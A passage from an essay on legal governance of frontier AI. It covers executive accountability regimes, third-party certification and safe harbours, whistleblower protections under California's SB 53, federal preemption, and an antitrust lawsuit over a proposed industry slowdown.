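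Under the United Kingdom's Senior Managers Regime for banks, introduced in 2016, a regulator approves each senior manager in advance, and the bank records what that person is responsible for. If something goes wrong in that area, the regulator can fine or ban a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it, without having to prove that anyone lied. In 2023 it fined Carlos Abarca, the former technology chief of TSB, £81,620 over a botched move to a new computer system in 2018, which locked customers out of their accounts.

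At an AI developer, one named executive could be responsible for testing for dangerous capabilities and another for containing agents. The regulator would check whether each had the authority and staff to do the job, and could refuse to approve anyone who didn't. This would make clear who reviews network logs or decides that a model has crossed a threshold. The fine for TSB's technology chief was small and late, so advance approval matters more than punishment. But the system needs an active regulator, and managers who fear personal blame may delay useful products for little gain in safety.

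New York may be the easiest place to try some of these proposals. Its Department of Financial Services already requires banks and insurers to file an annual cybersecurity statement signed by their highest-ranking executive and their security chief. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking authority over AI developers as broad. It is less clear whether that authority would allow the department to require a similar statement for each model.

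### Letting outsiders check

Kierans and colleagues want developers to keep records of how they identified risks, which trade-offs they made and why. A federal body would examine the records and certify developers whose practices were good enough, and certified developers would get a cap on their liability. The idea borrows from aviation, where developers of flight software have to document each stage of their work so that regulators can trace it. They also cite the Fukushima nuclear disaster as a warning, because Japanese operators had followed formal procedures beforehand while overlooking uncomfortable facts.

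The cap is the weakest part because, as with nuclear power, it would reduce a developer's incentive to prevent the largest harms. The certifier would have to be strict enough to make up for that. The documentation could help even without a cap. If most developers documented a particular test, a plaintiff could more easily show that the test was practical and that skipping it was careless. Courts can fault a company for skipping even an uncommon precaution, because they don't treat an industry's habits as proof of reasonable care. In a 1932 case that Kierans and colleagues cite, a court held tug owners liable for not carrying working radios even though few other tugs had them.

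The August 2025 draft of California's SB 53 required third-party audits, according to Stanford Law School (2025), but the final law does not. Instead, developers must describe how they use outside evaluators and how involved those evaluators were with each model, so a developer could apparently comply by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary system in which the government would license private bodies to set safety standards and check whether developers met them. A developer that joined would have a safe harbour from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models, but would lose it by breaking the rules. Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly. Under his proposal, several private bodies would compete, and they would inspect companies rather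 than individual models because models change almost weekly.

Competition could improve the standards, but it could also reward whichever body is easiest to satisfy. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks whose products they rated also paid them. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but they depend on the government noticing when a private inspector has become too lenient.

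A different difficulty arises if the catastrophe in the invented example could happen only through misuse. A developer that leaves out the precaution faces $50 million in expected damages, so protection from them is worth $50 million. If the private body requires the $200 million precaution, the developer gains by joining only if the safe harbour also saves it more than $150 million in ordinary lawsuits. If the body doesn't require it, the developer keeps the protection and loses its last financial reason to take the precaution. A voluntary system is therefore likely to work better for fraud and other common misuse than for catastrophe, for which verification would have to be compulsory.

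### Whistleblowers

All of these systems depend on information that employees have first. SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing safety staff who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, which makes it harder for directors to claim they didn't know about a problem.

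An employee who suffers retaliation for making a report can quickly ask a judge for a temporary order. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Regulatory Oversight (2025), a legal blog, notes that relief is limited to injunctions and attorneys' fees. That is weak protection for someone who could lose valuable shares along with their job. The order also protects only the employee, so a judge in such a case can't stop the model's release.

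The law covers only employees whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. The legislature removed contractors from the bill, though they do much of the industry's testing. An engineer in another role who discovers a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not reports of dangers that break no law. The simplest improvement would be to protect anyone who works on a frontier model.

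### Shields and federal preemption

Opponents of these laws have two main proposals, the first of which is to limit developers' liability. Ball's safe harbour would do this, as would the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025. The act would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI, provided the developers publish certain technical information. It does not appear to have become law. The reasoning is that a doctor can judge when to trust a tool, and that fear of lawsuits keeps useful tools off the market. These arguments make sense when the professional knows the tool's limits, but neither applies to bystanders harmed by a pandemic that AI helped cause.

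The other proposal is preemption, under which federal law would displace state AI laws. Its supporters say that developers can't follow fifty sets of rules and that the country might fall behind China. They have some support, since *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. But few of those laws concern catastrophic risk, and New York brought its law into line with California's.

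According to the California Attorney General's office, Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws and rejected it in July 2025. The White House then issued an executive order. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the order aimed to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. New York Governor Kathy Hochul still signed the RAISE Act soon afterwards. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and Congress does not appear to have passed a general preemption law since.

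A single national standard would be better than many state ones if it were at least as strict. Federal preemption without such a standard would remove the only American statutes written for catastrophic AI risk and leave that risk to the tort system, which handles it badly. President Trump has rejected calls for federal safety rules, so preemption in the near future would probably come without a replacement.

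### The suit over a slowdown

In theory, developers could agree among themselves to slow down without any new law. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to do this, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google DeepMind publicly agreed, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued the companies in a federal court in California, claiming they had violated antitrust laws.

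The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. The subscribers say that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want triple damages and an injunction. Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman had said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. The subscribers present these statements as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

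Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object only to a joint decision to slow down. They accept each company's right to slow down by itself, and that the companies can ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They don't say that the safety fears are invented.

A Supreme Court precedent helps them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, and argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider this defence, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and only Congress can make exceptions. The AI companies can answer that they agreed on nothing definite, or that they are developing common safety standards, which antitrust law often allows. The argument about standards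 works better for shared tests than for a promise to train more slowly.

The subscribers will also find it hard to prove injury. They need to show that without the agreement they would have had better models for the same money, but the companies have kept releasing new ones. The case is at an early stage, and no judge had certified a class as of 3 October (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

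An antitrust exemption looks unlikely. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He was giving his personal opinion, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* shows that the administration shares it. The suspicion is reasonable because a slowdown designed by the leading companies could also keep out smaller rivals.

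Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption too, but many wanted official guidance. One option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One contributor preferred regulation before harm occurs. This would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because if the law required every developer to pass the same test before a release, companies that failed would slow down without needing an agreement with each other.

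Antitrust law also shows that Congress can authorise suits over future harm. The Clayton Act lets any person seek an injunction against "threatened loss or damage" from an antitrust violation. A chatbot subscriber can therefore ask a federal judge to prevent harm from an illegal agreement among AI companies to slow development, but no federal statute gives the subscriber a comparable right over a dangerous model.
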